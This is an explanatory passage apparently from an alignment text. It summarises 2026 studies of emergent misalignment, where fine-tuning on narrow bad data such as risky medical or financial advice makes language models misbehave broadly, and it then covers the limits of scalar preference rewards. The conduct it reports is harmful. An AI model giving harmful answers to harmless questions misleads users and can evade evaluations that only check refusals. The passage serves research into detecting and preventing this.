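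Soligo and colleagues (2026) explain in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* why training would produce the general change. They showed that a model can learn to misbehave in only one domain if the loss includes a penalty for changing its answers elsewhere. In an earlier research update, models trained this way gave bad medical advice but answered general questions normally. Without the penalty, models learn the general solution because it reaches a lower loss and withstands disturbances better. A reader commenting on the update suggested that this is because a change of personality applies to every input, while a narrow policy has to link the behaviour to particular inputs.

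Emergent misalignment is therefore unlikely to come from a lack of capacity, since the same model can represent the narrow solution. The problem resembles the student's choice among probes that fit the data, because examples of bad medical advice fit both "give harmful advice" and "give harmful advice about medicine". The penalty provides the missing evidence about other domains.

A third account puts more weight on overlap between prompts. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that misalignment is uneven across questions, and that activations from before the fine-tuning predict which questions it will affect. Fine-tuning also shifted the activations for training and evaluation prompts in similar ways, and the shifts were more similar where the two sets of activations occupied similar subspaces. These results are consistent with a change made for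 one kind of prompt carrying over to others whose activations share the same directions. However, the evidence is correlational, and a general change of character could also affect some questions more than others.

Several findings suggest that a single bad-character direction is not the whole explanation. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tracked eight kinds of misaligned behaviour across 8 models and 13 fine-tuning datasets. Models with similar overall rates of misalignment could show very different behaviours. If one direction were responsible for everything, the behaviour profiles within a model should differ mainly in strength. They also warn that the usual misalignment rates depend on a small set of questions, the choice of judge and the thresholds, and can fail to distinguish misalignment from a loss of ability.

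In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) question how easily the effect can be reversed. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe answers to the same questions, then on the risky advice again. At first, 40 safe examples seemed to realign the model, and the second round of risky advice no longer misaligned it. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, the rapid realignment largely disappeared, and the risky advice could misalign the model again.

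The same study casts doubt on one internal sign of emergent misalignment. Earlier work had linked the onset to a sudden turn in the direction of the adapter's weights. Rao and colleagues saw such a turn in the first round of training but not in later ones, so it did not consistently accompany changes in behaviour. They reproduced the initial misalignment, so their results don't refute the basic effect, but they are a reason to doubt quick cures and single warning signs. They tested one model, mostly on one dataset.

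Rao and colleagues found no strong sign of misalignment on a benchmark of harmful requests. The failures were typically harmful answers to harmless questions, so a developer who checked only whether the model still refused dangerous requests could miss them.

### What a single reward can tell

Much value learning uses preferences instead of labelled values. In the usual method, people compare two answers, and a reward model learns to give each answer one number, r, so that

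P(people prefer answer 1) = 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)).

The language model then learns to produce answers that get a high reward. The reward is a single number for how good an answer is overall, so it doesn't show which value made the answer better or worse.

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of an answer's effects on each value. If care and honesty have equal weights, a kind lie and an unkind truth can get the same reward. Reinforcement learning then reinforces both equally, along with their other features, such as length and tone.

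Many varied comparisons can still reveal the weights. Each comparison gives the learner the sign of the weighted difference between two answers, so the hidden weights act as the teacher. If answers differed independently on 20 values and the learner knew by how much, weights picked at random from those that fit the data would reach 5% error after about 250 comparisons. With the 3,307 values from Claude's conversations, reaching 5% error would take about 41,000 comparisons. But most of these values are so rare that each would come up in at most about 16 of those comparisons.

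Values that always change together are a harder problem, because additional comparisons of the same kind don't help. Imagine that every privacy case in the training data is about a doctor who gossips, which violates both privacy and confidentiality. Three reward models could then agree on all of the data:

| Weight on privacy | Weight on confidentiality | Penalty for the gossiping doctor | Penalty for posting a stranger's address | Penalty for leaking a supplier's prices |
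|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The data determine only the sum of the two weights. A model with the weights in the last row would not penalize posting the address, even if it represented privacy and confidentiality in perpendicular directions. An exact numerical score for each answer wouldn't determine each weight either, since all three reward models give the gossiping doctor the same score.

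Developers can separate the two values by adding cases that involve only one of them, such as the address and the price list. They can also ask raters to judge each value separately. Yes-or-no verdicts on 20 values carry up to 20 bits per comparison instead of one, but raters must do more work and may disagree about what each value means. If a norm depends on a combination of conditions, as the guardian exception does, a weighted sum of separate values may not be able to express it. The training data then need pairs of cases that differ only in guardianship and have opposite verdicts.
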